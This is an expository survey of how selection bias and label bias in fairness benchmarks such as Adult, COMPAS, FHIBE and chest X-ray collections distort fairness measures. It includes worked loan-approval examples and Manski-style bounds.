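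Programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person need test sets made up of pairs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a set of tables from the US standards agency last updated in March 2025, compares these programs by age, sex and region of birth. To measure false matches, NIST pairs good portraits of different people who share all three characteristics. Such people tend to look alike, so this is a harder test than pairing strangers at random. To measure missed matches, it compares ordinary airport photographs with good portraits. Bad lighting can therefore cause gaps in missed matches, while gaps in false matches appear even with excellent photographs. In 2019, NIST found that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for White ones.

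There is some evidence of progress on a third task, estimating a person's age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that differences between demographic groups are shrinking among the newest programs companies have submitted to NIST.

The benchmarks have improved less. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort faces into ten skin tones and ran it on widely used face datasets. None of them, including FACET and FairFace, which were designed for testing fairness, had a substantial share of the five darkest tones. The model chose the exact tone 43% of the time on its own test data and came within one tone 87% of the time. On FACET, these figures were 27% and 70%. That is accurate enough to show that dark skin is rare in a dataset, but not to estimate the share of a single tone. Human annotators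 also found the task hard, agreeing on the exact tone only 39% of the time.

Matias and colleagues compare each dataset with an ideal in which every skin tone makes up 10%. No country has such a population, so an overall error rate from an even dataset would not describe any real group of users. An even mix is useful for comparing groups because each gets enough photographs. But the comparison also depends on whether the people within each group are typical of it, and counting skin tones doesn't show whether they are.

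Consent also affects who is in a benchmark. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 image datasets used to study fairness. Only four mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their makers. The paper's own dataset, FHIBE, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented, were paid and described their own ancestry and pronouns. Africa supplies 44.7% of the photographs and North America 6.0%. An earlier estimate for FACET, another image dataset, gives 2.8% for Africa and 7.7% for North America, with half the photographs from Europe.

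FHIBE is much better than older benchmarks at showing whether a program fails on people those benchmarks left out. Its subjects are still volunteers who heard about the project through data companies and chose which pictures of themselves to send. Dividing the photographs by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine photographs per group. For a program that is right 90% of the time, an accuracy estimate based on nine photographs has a standard error of 10 percentage points, even if every photograph shows a different person.

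### The people and the cut-off in Adult

Adult, a set of American census records, is the best-known benchmark for models that use tabular data. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). By 2021 it had appeared in more than 300 papers on fairness. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced its 48,842 rows to a 1994 government survey and reconstructed a slightly larger version that includes each person's actual income.

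The Adult dataset includes only people over 16 who work at least an hour a week and have more than a token income. Ding and colleagues used similar filters for ACSIncome, their replacement for Adult, which requires an income of at least $100. These filters make sense for claims about workers, but they select on the outcome if the claim is about the whole population, because everyone with an income below $100 also falls below the $50,000 threshold for Y=1.

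Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in group A and 150 of 1,000 in group B earn more than $50,000. If the filters remove 100 low earners from group A and 300 from group B, the base rate rises from 0.300 to 0.333 in group A and from 0.150 to 0.214 in group B, so the gap shrinks from −0.150 to −0.119. The gap in true positive rates stays the same because the filters remove no high earners.

The survey's designers also gave each row a weight to make the sample representative of the US population. Adult includes this weight as a column, alongside age and education. An analyst who counts every row equally therefore describes the people in the file, who may differ from American workers in general.

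A larger problem is that the $50,000 cut-off distorts comparisons of accuracy between groups. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and 76% of all Americans, 88% of Black Americans and 89% of women earned less than $50,000. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right at about those rates. Ding and colleagues trained an ordinary model that was right for 85% of everyone, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. An auditor who compared these figures would conclude that the model served Black people and women best, but it was more accurate for them mainly because so few of them earned more than $50,000.

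They then moved the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000 and retrained the model each time. The gaps in decision rates and true positive rates changed substantially, as did the accuracy apparently lost by removing them. Satisfying statistical parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000, so hundreds of papers had tested their methods at an unusually easy cut-off. With one method of enforcing statistical parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs, there were so few positives that the confidence intervals became too wide to compare methods.

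Ding and colleagues used newer surveys to test the effect of changing the state or the year. One method for reducing unfairness cut the gap in decision rates by about 10 percentage points in some states and hardly at all in others. Another, which adjusts the threshold for each group, lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. A model that satisfied statistical parity in the state it was trained on often violated it elsewhere, and the change could go in either direction. Changing the year had less effect. A model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap between White and Black people hardly changed.

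A bank should therefore be wary of a fairness result from another region, even a recent one. However, these results cover only five years, with no recession, so they are weak evidence that gaps are generally stable over time.

| | 1994 survey | 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49,531 | 1.6 million |
| Share earning more than $50,000 | About 24% | 37% |
| True positive rate, White people | 0.580 | 0.665 |
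| True positive rate, Black people | 0.465 | 0.517 |
| Gap | −0.115 | −0.148 |

Ding and colleagues conclude from this comparison that neither more data nor the passage of time necessarily reduces a gap. The claim about data is sound, because a larger sample mostly reduces random error. The claim about time is less certain, because inflation had made $50,000 a much more common income by 2018. The two columns therefore use different cut-offs in practice, and the paper's own experiments show that the cut-off changes the gap.

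### The people in the COMPAS data

ProPublica's COMPAS data cover only people arrested and then scored in Broward County. Most answered the questionnaire on the day they went to jail or the day after. For a judge in Broward County, this group is close to the right target population, but it does not represent people who commit crimes without being arrested.

The file that most researchers use also wrongly includes some people whom ProPublica could not follow for two full years. ProPublica stopped collecting arrest records at the end of March 2016, so it had two years of records only for people scored by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people scored later who had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. Barenstein found 998 such people among the 7,214 in the file. Without them, the share of people with a new arrest within two years falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

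The mistake is a clear case of selection on the outcome. The file has about 3,250 people with a new arrest within two years, which is 1.44 times the correct number of about 2,250. It has the correct number of people without a new arrest. The false positive rate uses only people without a new arrest, so it does not change. Barenstein found that the false negative rate and accuracy also changed little, but the predictive values changed substantially.

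The mistake's effect on the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe depends on whether it affected Black and White defendants equally. If it did, dividing both groups' re-arrest counts by 1.44 gives a rough correction.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, published file | 0.394 | 0.514 | +0.120 |
| Base rate, corrected | 0.310 | 0.423 | +0.113 |
| Positive predictive value, published file | 0.591 | 0.630 | +0.038 |
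| Positive predictive value, corrected | 0.501 | 0.541 | +0.040 |
| False positive rate, both versions | 0.235 | 0.448 | +0.214 |

On this assumption, both sides' comparisons still hold, but only about half of the people COMPAS flagged were arrested again within two years, rather than three-fifths. A flag is therefore a weaker sign of re-arrest.

According to *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), Bao and colleagues objected more broadly in 2021 to using criminal justice data as a purely technical test bed. A new arrest is a poor measure of crime, and there is no reliable record to correct it against. The recorded race may be wrong, racial bias affects the other recorded facts, and the selection of whose outcomes are recorded distorts the data further. A method that narrows a gap in these data may therefore do nothing for actual defendants, yet readers can easily take the result as advice for courts.

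*Beyond Incompatibility* accepts these objections but still reports results on COMPAS, as a technical comparison with earlier work on the same data. This is a common reason for keeping a flawed benchmark. It is reasonable for testing whether a new algorithm does what its designers intended, but not for judging whether COMPAS, or any replacement, is fair.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Medical researchers also argued about whether a gap came from a model or from its test data. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays and measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients a model labels healthy. The rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose scan a doctor reads first, these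 patients would wait longer.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected in 2022 that the data could have produced these gaps. The groups differed in other ways, such as age and how common each disease was. The labels were also unreliable, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues stood by their conclusion in a published reply.

Label errors alone could produce a gap between groups. Suppose a hospital's model misses 14% of ill patients in both groups and correctly recognises 90% of healthy ones. The labels in group A are correct, but of every 1,000 patients in group B whom the labelling software marked as ill, 100 are actually healthy. The model classifies 126 of the 900 ill patients and 90 of the 100 healthy ones as healthy. An auditor counts all 216 as missed diagnoses and reports a rate of 21.6% in group B against 14% in group A, though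 the true rates are equal. In real data, label errors could also hide a gap if the model has learned to repeat them.

Glocker and colleagues examined the other half of the objection in 2023. They resampled the test sets from two of the collections so that racial groups were alike in age and in how common disease was. The gaps in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear.

This can happen, for example, when the model misses more young patients than old ones, group B has more young patients, and the model also does slightly worse on group B at every age.

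| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ill patients who are under 50 | 20% | 60% | |
| Missed among ill patients under 50 | 30% | 35% | +0.05 |
| Missed among ill patients aged 50 or over | 10% | 15% | +0.05 |
| Missed in the original test set | 14% | 27% | +0.13 |
| Missed after resampling group B to match group A's ages | 14% | 19% | +0.05 |

Resampling here works like reweighting. The hospital draws young patients in group B one-third as often as before and older ones twice as often, which removes 8 of the 13 points.

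Whether those 8 points were an artefact depends on why the patients in group B are younger. The hospital may serve equally old patients from both groups, but most of group B's files in the collection may come from its student clinic. The age difference then exists only in the test set, and resampling correctly removes it. But if people in group B do fall ill younger, the model will miss 27% of the group's ill patients when the hospital uses it, and reporting 19% would understate the harm.

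The smaller gap is still useful in the second case because it shows that the model treats patients of the same age differently. Comparing it with the full gap suggests that improving the model for young patients would help group B most. A hospital should report both figures and say which population each describes.

Matching the groups on disease prevalence raises the same question. If a hospital only drops healthy patients at random, the share of ill patients the model misses does not change, although the positive predictive value does. But if it matches the frequency of each disease, it also changes which diseases the ill patients have. A group that gets more of a disease the model recognises poorly will then look better served than it is. Resampling also can't correct wrong labels, so balancing the first hospital's patients would not remove its false gap.

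### Benchmarks with a known bias

These disputes are hard to resolve because nobody has a correct version of the data to compare against. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) therefore start with data they assume to be fair and add a known bias to a copy. They train models on the biased copy and test them on the original. Of nine earlier comparisons of methods for reducing unfairness, they found that only two used datasets with both a fair and a biased version.

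Legast and colleagues started with student datasets, chosen because boys and girls, or men and women, passed at nearly the same rate. In one, a Portuguese school dataset of 649 students, the gap in pass rates is −0.057. They then removed members of the disadvantaged group, with low scorers the most likely to be removed, to imitate people who don't apply because they expect to fail. Measured by statistical parity difference, models looked fairer on the resulting test sets than on the original data. On the original data, they found no general conflict between fairness and accuracy, although researchers often report one from biased benchmarks.

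This design shows exactly how a given kind of selection changes a result, which is not possible with Adult or COMPAS. Its weakness is that it assumes the original data are fair. Equal pass rates among enrolled students do not show that equally able people had the same chance to enrol, just as equal hiring rates did not show that the firm that women avoided was fair.

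## Which measures change under which kind of selection, 2018 to 2026

Selection affects different fairness measures in different ways. If a bank loses the files of some defaulters, for example, the true positive rate it calculates is still right, but the approval rate is not. For a fixed model, simple algebra is enough to work out which measures stay correct. Since 2018, researchers have also run experiments, mostly with models that they retrained on the selected data, and their results sometimes seem to contradict the algebra.

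### Three conditions for a fixed model

By Bayes' theorem, the true positive rate in a test set is related to the rate in the target population by

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a, S=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a) × P(S=1 | Ŷ=1, Y=1, A=a) / P(S=1 | Y=1, A=a).

The last two terms compare an approved repayer's chance of being in the test set with the average repayer's chance. If these are equal, their ratio is 1 and the measured rate is right apart from sampling error. The same argument with Y=0 covers the false positive rate. Exchanging Y and Ŷ covers the predictive values, and leaving out Y covers the decision rate. So within each group:

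- Error rates survive if S is independent of Ŷ given Y and A.
- Predictive values survive if S is independent of Y given Ŷ and A.
- Decision rates survive if S is independent of Ŷ given A.

The effect on each rate is easy to calculate from the share of each cell of the confusion matrix that the bank keeps. The odds that the model approves a repayer, for instance, are multiplied by

(share of true positives kept) / (share of false negatives kept).

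For the positive predictive value, the denominator is the share of false positives kept. It follows that error rates and predictive values can all survive only if the bank keeps the same share of all four cells, which amounts to random selection within the group. (A gap can also come out right by accident, if selection moves the rates of both groups by the same amount.)

The table applies this to the loan example. Group A's records are complete. Group B's records are missing half its defaulters in case 1, half the applicants the model refused in case 2, and half the false negatives and half the false positives in case 3. The figures are group B's rates, with the gap from group A in brackets.

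| | Complete | Case 1: defaulters | Case 2: refused applicants | Case 3: model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP, FN, FP, TN | 320, 80, 150, 450 | 320, 80, 75, 225 | 320, 40, 150, 225 | 320, 40, 75, 450 |
| Base rate | 0.40 (−0.20) | 0.57 (−0.03) | 0.49 (−0.11) | 0.41 (−0.19) |
| Decision rate | 0.47 (−0.11) | 0.56 (−0.02) | 0.64 (+0.06) | 0.45 (−0.13) |
| True positive rate | 0.80 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 0.89 (+0.09) | 0.89 (+0.09) |
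| False positive rate | 0.25 (0) | 0.25 (0) | 0.40 (+0.15) | 0.14 (−0.11) |
| Positive predictive value | 0.68 (−0.15) | 0.81 (−0.02) | 0.68 (−0.15) | 0.81 (−0.02) |
| Negative predictive value | 0.85 (+0.13) | 0.74 (+0.02) | 0.85 (+0.13) | 0.92 (+0.20) |
| Accuracy | 0.77 (−0.01) | 0.78 (0.00) | 0.74 (−0.04) | 0.87 (+0.09) |

In case 1 the error rates are right, but the gaps in approvals and in predictive value have almost disappeared. An auditor would probably pass this model on every measure in the table. In case 2 the predictive values are right, but the gap in approvals has changed sign. Reweighting can correct this if the bank knows what share of refused applicants is missing. In case 3 every measure changes, and the model looks more accurate than it is because the missing people are the ones it got wrong.

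Case 1 is the most convenient for an auditor who cares about error rates, but it is probably rare in lending. A bank testing a new model has outcomes only for people its old model approved. Because both models use similar facts, repayers the new model would approve are more likely to have recorded outcomes than repayers it would refuse. The first condition then fails, even though the new model has never been used to decide a loan. Case 1 is more realistic when an auditor deliberately samples people by outcome.

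### Six measures on data with injected bias

Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, tested whether six fairness measures could detect a bias they had added to the data. They used records on 129,993 Americans, each with a score between 0 and 1 for the chance of signing up for a state agency's services. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as a positive outcome.

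To create selection bias, they kept all Black people, 80% of White people with positive outcomes and 20% of those with negative outcomes. This quadrupled the odds of a positive outcome among White people and raised their base rate from 0.54 to 0.82. To create label bias, they lowered the cut-off for a positive outcome to 0.3 for White people and raised it to 0.7 for Black people. They then trained a logistic model on each version of the data and tested it on held-out records with the same bias.

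Four of the measures were gaps between groups in average prediction, true positive rate, false positive rate and average residual, where a residual is the prediction minus the recorded outcome. The other two were the disparate impact ratio and normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the decision about a person is independent of their group.

In the first experiment, Hinnefeld and colleagues used only White people and assigned race at random, so the two groups had equal base rates. All six measures were closest to fair on the data without injected bias, and most changed about equally under selection bias and wrong labels. In the second, they kept the real groups, whose base rates were 0.12 and 0.54. Every measure indicated substantial unfairness even without injected bias. Most changed more under selection bias than under wrong labels, which hardly affected them. They concluded that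 no measure suits every case and that an auditor needs some idea of the true base rates before interpreting any of them.

The gaps in error rates are consistent with the first condition above, because each version of the data produced a new model. With correct labels, selection depended only on race and outcome, so the error rates of a fixed model should have stayed the same. In the first experiment, race was unrelated to everything else about a person, so a model that ignored race would have had equal error rates across races, apart from chance. The models presumably used race, and learned from the selected data that White people were more likely to sign up. The measures therefore detected a real change in the model, which the study's design cannot separate from an error in the measurement.

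### A fair model can fail a parity test

Favier and colleagues look at measurement separately. They imagine a "fair world" in which some fairness condition holds, treat the recorded data as a distorted sample of it, and ask how the model that is right for the fair world would score on the recorded data.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 have an 80% chance of repaying and 500 have a 20% chance, so the base rate of repayment is 0.50 in both groups. A model that approves only the applicants with an 80% chance satisfies statistical parity, and no model using these scores is more accurate. Now suppose the bank loses its records of half of group B's defaulters.

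| Group B | In the fair world | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of repaying | 400 repay, 100 default | 400 repay, 50 default |
| 20% chance of repaying | 100 repay, 400 default | 100 repay, 200 default |
| Share the model approves | 500 of 1,000 (0.50) | 450 of 750 (0.60) |

The records show a gap of +0.10 in favour of group B, although the model is perfectly fair. The lost defaulters mostly had low scores, so the remaining people are better risks on average. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that when selection favours people with good outcomes in one group but not the other, a fair model's gap in average score does not shrink to zero, however much data the bank collects. The only exception is when the recorded facts are unrelated to the outcome in the affected group.

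A developer who trusts the records might close the gap by refusing 75 of the 450 better applicants, chosen at random. The recorded approval rates would then both be 0.50, but the new model would approve only 417 of all 1,000 applicants in group B, a real gap of −0.08.

Wrong labels do not cause this problem. They change Y but not the list of applicants, so the gap in approvals is the same whether the auditor uses the recorded outcomes or the true ones. Favier and colleagues use this difference to explain a simulation in *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019). In that simulation, several methods that reduced the parity gap during training worked under label bias but failed under selection bias. One method worked under both because it measured the gap on a separate, unselected sample of people without recorded outcomes. A bank often has such a sample in its complete file of applications.

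Favier and colleagues prove that any recorded gap in base rates could come from a world with equal base rates and some pattern of selection, so the recorded data alone cannot show whether selection has affected the base rates. The loan applicants in the running example could be one such sample. If group B really had 900 repayers and 600 defaulters, its base rate would be 0.60, like group A's. Selection that removed 500 of the repayers would leave the 400 repayers and 600 defaulters in the table.

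A stronger assumption, which can be tested, is that in the fair world people with the same recorded facts have the same chance of a good outcome in every group. If selection then depends only on group and outcome, one group's recorded odds must be a constant multiple of the other's. In one of the paper's toy datasets, the odds of success are 3/4 for men and 1/2 for women with a master's degree, and 1 for men and 2/3 for women with a doctorate. The women's odds are two-thirds of the men's in both cases, so selection could explain the difference. In another dataset, men's odds are four times women's among people with a master's degree but equal to women's at the other levels, so this kind of selection cannot be the whole explanation. Real selection usually depends on more than group and outcome, so failing the test does not rule out selection as the explanation.

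### When an unbiased rate is still unreliable

Under the first condition, an auditor can change the balance of repayers and defaulters without affecting error rates. Yet Brzezinski and colleagues found that the gap in true positive rates is sensitive to that balance, and recommend using the gaps in accuracy and approval rates for imbalanced data.

One study treated all possible pairs of confusion matrices for 56 people as equally likely and counted the values that each measure could take at different base rates. When only 2 of the 56 people had a positive outcome, one in each group, each group's true positive rate could only be 0 or 1. The gap between the groups therefore had three possible values and was often 0. When a group had no positive cases, its true positive rate was undefined. The gaps in accuracy and approval rates could take a wide range of values at every base rate.

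The expected rate can still be correct. Suppose a model approves 80% of repayers in group A and 50% in group B, and the test set contains two repayers from each group. The measured gap averages −0.30, which is correct. But in any one test set it can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and it is exactly 0 a third of the time, so an auditor who saw a gap of 0 would have no reason to think the model fair.

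Brzezinski and colleagues drew subsets of 1,100 people from the Adult census data, half of them women, and varied the share with high incomes from 1% to 99%. For each subset, they trained six kinds of model on two-thirds of the people and tested them on the rest, repeating this 50 times. The gaps in accuracy and approvals were the most stable. The gap in true positive rates became erratic when few people had high incomes, and the gap in false positive rates did so when few had low incomes. The gaps in predictive values were even less stable.

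At a share of 1%, a test set of about 363 people contains three or four high earners, so the erratic results are unsurprising. The models also changed, because the researchers retrained them at every share. At 1%, the random forest identified an average of only 3% of high earners. When a model identifies almost no high earners, its true positive rates for men and women are both near zero, so they are nearly equal without benefiting either group.

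The recommendation to use accuracy and approval rates is therefore sound only for statistical precision. In case 1 of the loan example, the approval gap is stable but wrong, while the gap in true positive rates is correct. An auditor worried about precision can deliberately collect more repayers, since sampling by outcome does not bias the error rates.

### Three kinds of selection on student data

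Legast and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment so far. They evaluated every model on both a biased test set and the original one, which makes it possible to separate a change in the model from an error in the measurement. Their data come from two Portuguese schools and two online courses, and the outcome is whether a student passed.

| Dataset | Students | Disadvantaged group | Gap in pass rates |
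|---|---|---|---|
| School | 649 | Boys (41%) | −0.057 |
| School, balanced | 532 | Boys (50%) | 0 |
| Online science course | 7,040 | Men (82%) | −0.025 |
| Online social science course | 7,632 | Men (12%) | −0.026 |

The simulations covered three kinds of selection, each removing up to 90% of the people affected. Random selection removed members of the disadvantaged group at random. Self-selection removed members of the same group, with low scorers most likely to be removed. Malicious selection removed disadvantaged students who had passed and advantaged students who had failed, as someone might do to make the disadvantaged group look bad. The simulations also included label bias for comparison, created by lowering the disadvantaged group's marks.

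They trained a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest on each version, with and without eight methods for reducing unfairness. They then calculated accuracy, the statistical parity difference, the equalized odds difference, the generalized entropy index and a variant of the consistency score.

Label bias did not affect measurements of statistical parity or consistency, which do not use outcomes, but it distorted the other three measures. Selection distorted all five, though its errors were generally smaller than those from label bias, and smallest for consistency and equalized odds.

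The direction of the error in statistical parity depended on who was missing from the data. Under malicious selection, models looked less fair than they were. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women pass, and a model predicts every result correctly. If half the men who passed and half the women who failed are missing, the model predicts a pass for 25 of 75 men and 50 of 75 women, a gap of −0.33 instead of 0.

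Under self-selection, models looked fairer than they were. For example, using calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Suppose half of group B, mostly people with low scores, does not apply.

| Score in group B | All potential applicants | Actual applicants | Of these, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 150 | 60 |
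| 0.6 | 200 | 150 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The bank now approves 250 of 500 applicants from group B, so the gap in approval rates shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20. The group's true positive rate rises from 0.50 to 0.68 and its false positive rate from 0.17 to 0.32, because the bank would have refused most of the people who stayed away, both those who would have repaid and those who would not. The positive predictive value hardly changes, from 0.67 to 0.68. Calibration does not change, because people with the same score are equally likely to apply whether or not they would repay.

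The finding that selection distorted all five measures should be treated with some caution for equalized odds. Malicious selection depends only on group and outcome, so the error rates of a fixed model should on average stay the same. Much of the variation is probably sampling error. In the balanced school data, a test set has about 106 students. Removing 90% of the targeted students leaves about four of the boys who passed and one of the girls who failed, so the girls' false positive rate depends on a single person. The equalized odds difference also takes the larger of two gaps, which exaggerates random error. Self-selection does change the error rates, because it removes the weaker students even among those who passed, and a model is more likely to predict that weaker students will fail.

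Even random selection can change accuracy and the entropy index without changing any group's rates. Both are averages over everyone in the test set, so they change when one group's share of it shrinks.

### Methods that were fair only on the biased test set

Comparing test sets matters most when judging methods that reduce unfairness. Legast and colleagues found that under selection bias, the methods that did best on the original data barely changed statistical parity on the biased test set. A parity difference near zero on the biased test set was a sign of an unfair model. The table summarises how the eight methods did on the original data.

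| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing: weight training cases so that recorded base rates match | Helped | Helped a lot | Helped a lot |
| Massaging: change borderline training labels so that base rates match | Helped | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Unawareness: remove group membership from the training data | Helped | Helped a lot | Helped a lot |
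| Equalized odds: change some decisions by lot to match error rates | No help | No help | No help |
| Calibrated equalized odds: replace some people's scores with the group average | No help | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Reject option, for statistical parity: change the least certain decisions | Helped a lot | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Reject option, for equal opportunity | Varied | Varied | Added unfairness |
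| Reject option, for average odds | Varied | Varied | No help |

Massaging does badly under selection because the recorded labels are correct, so changing them introduces label bias. Massaging and the reject option also change outcomes only in favour of the group that the developer has named as disadvantaged. Under self-selection, that group already looks more successful in the records than it is, so these methods make the error larger.

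Reweighing should work well in theory, since its weights reverse the change in odds that selection causes. Favier and colleagues got disappointing results from it in simulations and suspected that random forests respond weakly to weights. That explanation looks doubtful, because Legast and colleagues got good results with random forests. Unawareness probably did well because sex had almost no relation to passing in the original data. It would be a poor choice where other facts reveal a person's group.

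Selection harmed training less than it harmed measurement. On the two large online courses, models trained on heavily selected data were about as accurate and fair as those trained on the original data, as long as the recorded features predicted results well. When the features were less predictive, self-selection made the models less fair, and removing the disadvantaged group from the training data sometimes worked better than keeping a distorted sample of it. If good data on a small group are scarce, it may therefore be better to save them for the test set. This advice assumes the same features predict success equally well in both groups, which a developer cannot check without data on both.

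### Fairness and accuracy on biased test sets

Many studies report that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. A simple argument for this is that the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness condition cannot be more accurate than the most accurate model overall. This argument applies only to data that describe the target population correctly, because accuracy on a biased test set partly measures how well the model reproduces the bias.

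The lost defaulters in the fair-world example can create a false conflict between accuracy and fairness. The fair model is right about 600 of the 750 people in group B's records, or 80%. Closing the recorded gap by refusing 75 good applicants reduces this to 72%, so the developer sees a trade-off, even though the fair world has no gap to close.

Wick and colleagues found that label bias completely reversed the relationship between fairness and accuracy. They simulated biased and unbiased outcomes for people in the COMPAS data and compared models that enforced statistical parity to different degrees. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased outcomes but more accurate on the unbiased ones. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) reports the same pattern on a school dataset with biased and unbiased labels. The methods that best combined fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did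 worse on the unbiased ones.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that requiring equal opportunity can correct for selection in the training data. Suppose the best model would approve 1,000 people in group B, of whom 700 would repay and 300 would default. If the training data contain only 40% of the group's repayers, those 1,000 people appear as 280 repayers and 300 defaulters. A model trained only for accuracy will refuse them all. Equal opportunity prevents this, because the model would then have to refuse every repayer in group A as well, which would reduce accuracy there too much.

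The method works because randomly dropping repayers leaves the true positive rate unchanged, so the best model still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data, though not statistical parity. In Blum and Stangl's example, half of each group are repayers and the model is perfect. If half of group B's repayers are missing from the data, the model approves a third of the remaining group B members and half of group A, so a developer who insisted on parity would reject the best model.

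Their proof assumes unlimited data, equal base rates and equally predictable outcomes in the two groups. If group B is less than half the population and the best model is wrong about fewer than a third of people, enforcing equal opportunity recovers that model however many repayers are missing, as long as some remain. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) explains why this works. Dropping repayers at random lowers the recorded chance of repayment throughout group B but keeps the applicants in the same order, so the developer only has to find the right threshold for the group. Enforcing equal opportunity finds it when the assumptions hold. Developers can try this on their own data with *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022), which discards a chosen share of group B's positive cases and evaluates the resulting model on the original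 data.

Legast and colleagues draw the broadest conclusion, arguing that the usual search for the best trade-off can hinder useful methods because it favors models that stay close to biased data. On their original test sets, several methods improved accuracy and fairness together. Statistical parity and equalized odds always improved together, and group and individual measures did not generally conflict.

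The result depends heavily on treating the original data as fair, with nearly equal pass rates in both groups. A perfect model then satisfies statistical parity almost exactly, so making predictions more accurate tends to reduce the gap. Equal base rates also remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates that Kleinberg and colleagues proved. The researchers excluded the ordinary school data from this part of the analysis because its gap of −0.057 was too large to meet the assumption. The balanced version meets it only because they had removed 117 girls who passed, which is itself selection on the outcome.

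Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the argument may seem to "beg the question". They reply that the result was not guaranteed, because a model that decides at random is also fair. This is correct, and the experiments show that existing methods can find models that are both fairer and more accurate. But the experiments show this only for populations in which the groups have the same chance of success.

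Where base rates really differ, the conflict can remain even with perfect records. With the complete set of calibrated scores, a single threshold of 0.5 gives the right decision for 1,400 of the 2,000 loan applicants (70%), while the separate thresholds and lottery that satisfy equalized odds do so for about 1,333 (67%). This loss of accuracy is real because the data include every applicant and record every outcome correctly. A bank that saw the same loss in its own records could not tell from them whether it was real or caused by selection.

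## Bounds on a measure when the selection process is unknown, 1989 to 2026

A bank that does not know why some of its records are missing can still calculate a range that must contain the true value of a measure, apart from sampling error. It fills in the missing outcomes to make the measure as low as possible, then as high as possible, and reports the two results as bounds.

### Filling in the missing outcomes both ways

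Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, proposed these bounds when many economists had lost faith in Heckman's model. If S=1 means that a person's outcome is on record, then

P(Y=1, S=1) ≤ P(Y=1) ≤ P(Y=1, S=1) + P(S=0).

The lower bound treats every missing outcome as negative, and the upper bound treats them all as positive. The bounds differ by the share of people whose outcomes are missing.

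The 1988 version of Manski's paper applies this to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them again six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 men with a home was therefore between 21/106, or 0.20, and 63/106, or 0.59. Of 31 women, the interviewers found 14 again and 3 had a home, so the share of all 31 was between 0.10 and 0.65. Among the people found again, women were less likely than men to have a home (0.21 against 0.33), but among everyone first interviewed, the women's share minus the men's could have been anywhere from −0.50 to +0.45.

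The same method works on the version of the loan example in which half of group B's 530 refused applicants have no outcome. The group's records contain 320 true positives, 150 false positives, 40 false negatives, 225 true negatives and 265 people whose outcomes are unknown. If none of the 265 would have repaid, the true positive rate is 320/360, or 0.89. If all of them would have, it is 320/625, or 0.51. Group A has complete records and a rate of 0.80, so group B's rate minus group A's lies between −0.29 and +0.09.

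The decision rate and the positive predictive value are still known exactly, at 0.47 and 0.68, because the bank knows that it refused all 265 people and neither rate depends on whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

An auditor who combines several rates has to fill in the missing outcomes the same way for all of them. If all 265 applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is at its lowest and the false positive rate is at its highest, 0.40. The two rates can't both be at their lowest. Combining the separate extremes would give a range of −0.15 to +0.12 for the average odds difference, which is wider than its actual range of −0.07 to +0.04.

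### Adding an assumption

The bank may have outcomes for the other half of the refused applicants because another lender accepted them. That lender probably chose the better risks, so the bank might assume that the 265 people the lender turned down would have repaid at a rate no higher than the 15.1% among those the lender accepted. At most 40 of the 265 would then have repaid, and the gap lies between 0 and +0.09. This assumption rules out any disadvantage for group B in the true positive rate. It would be wrong if the other lender specialised in risky borrowers at high interest rates.

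A more cautious bank could limit how much the repayment rates of the two halves differ without assuming which is higher. It could assume that the rate among people without outcomes is between 1/k and k times the rate among those with outcomes. The number k is a sensitivity parameter, which controls how far an assumption may fail.

| k | Repayers among the 265 | True positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
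| 1 (missing at random) | 40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 27 to 60 | 0.76 to 0.83 | −0.04 to +0.03 |
| 2 | 20 to 80 | 0.73 to 0.84 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| 3 | 13 to 120 | 0.67 to 0.86 | −0.13 to +0.06 |
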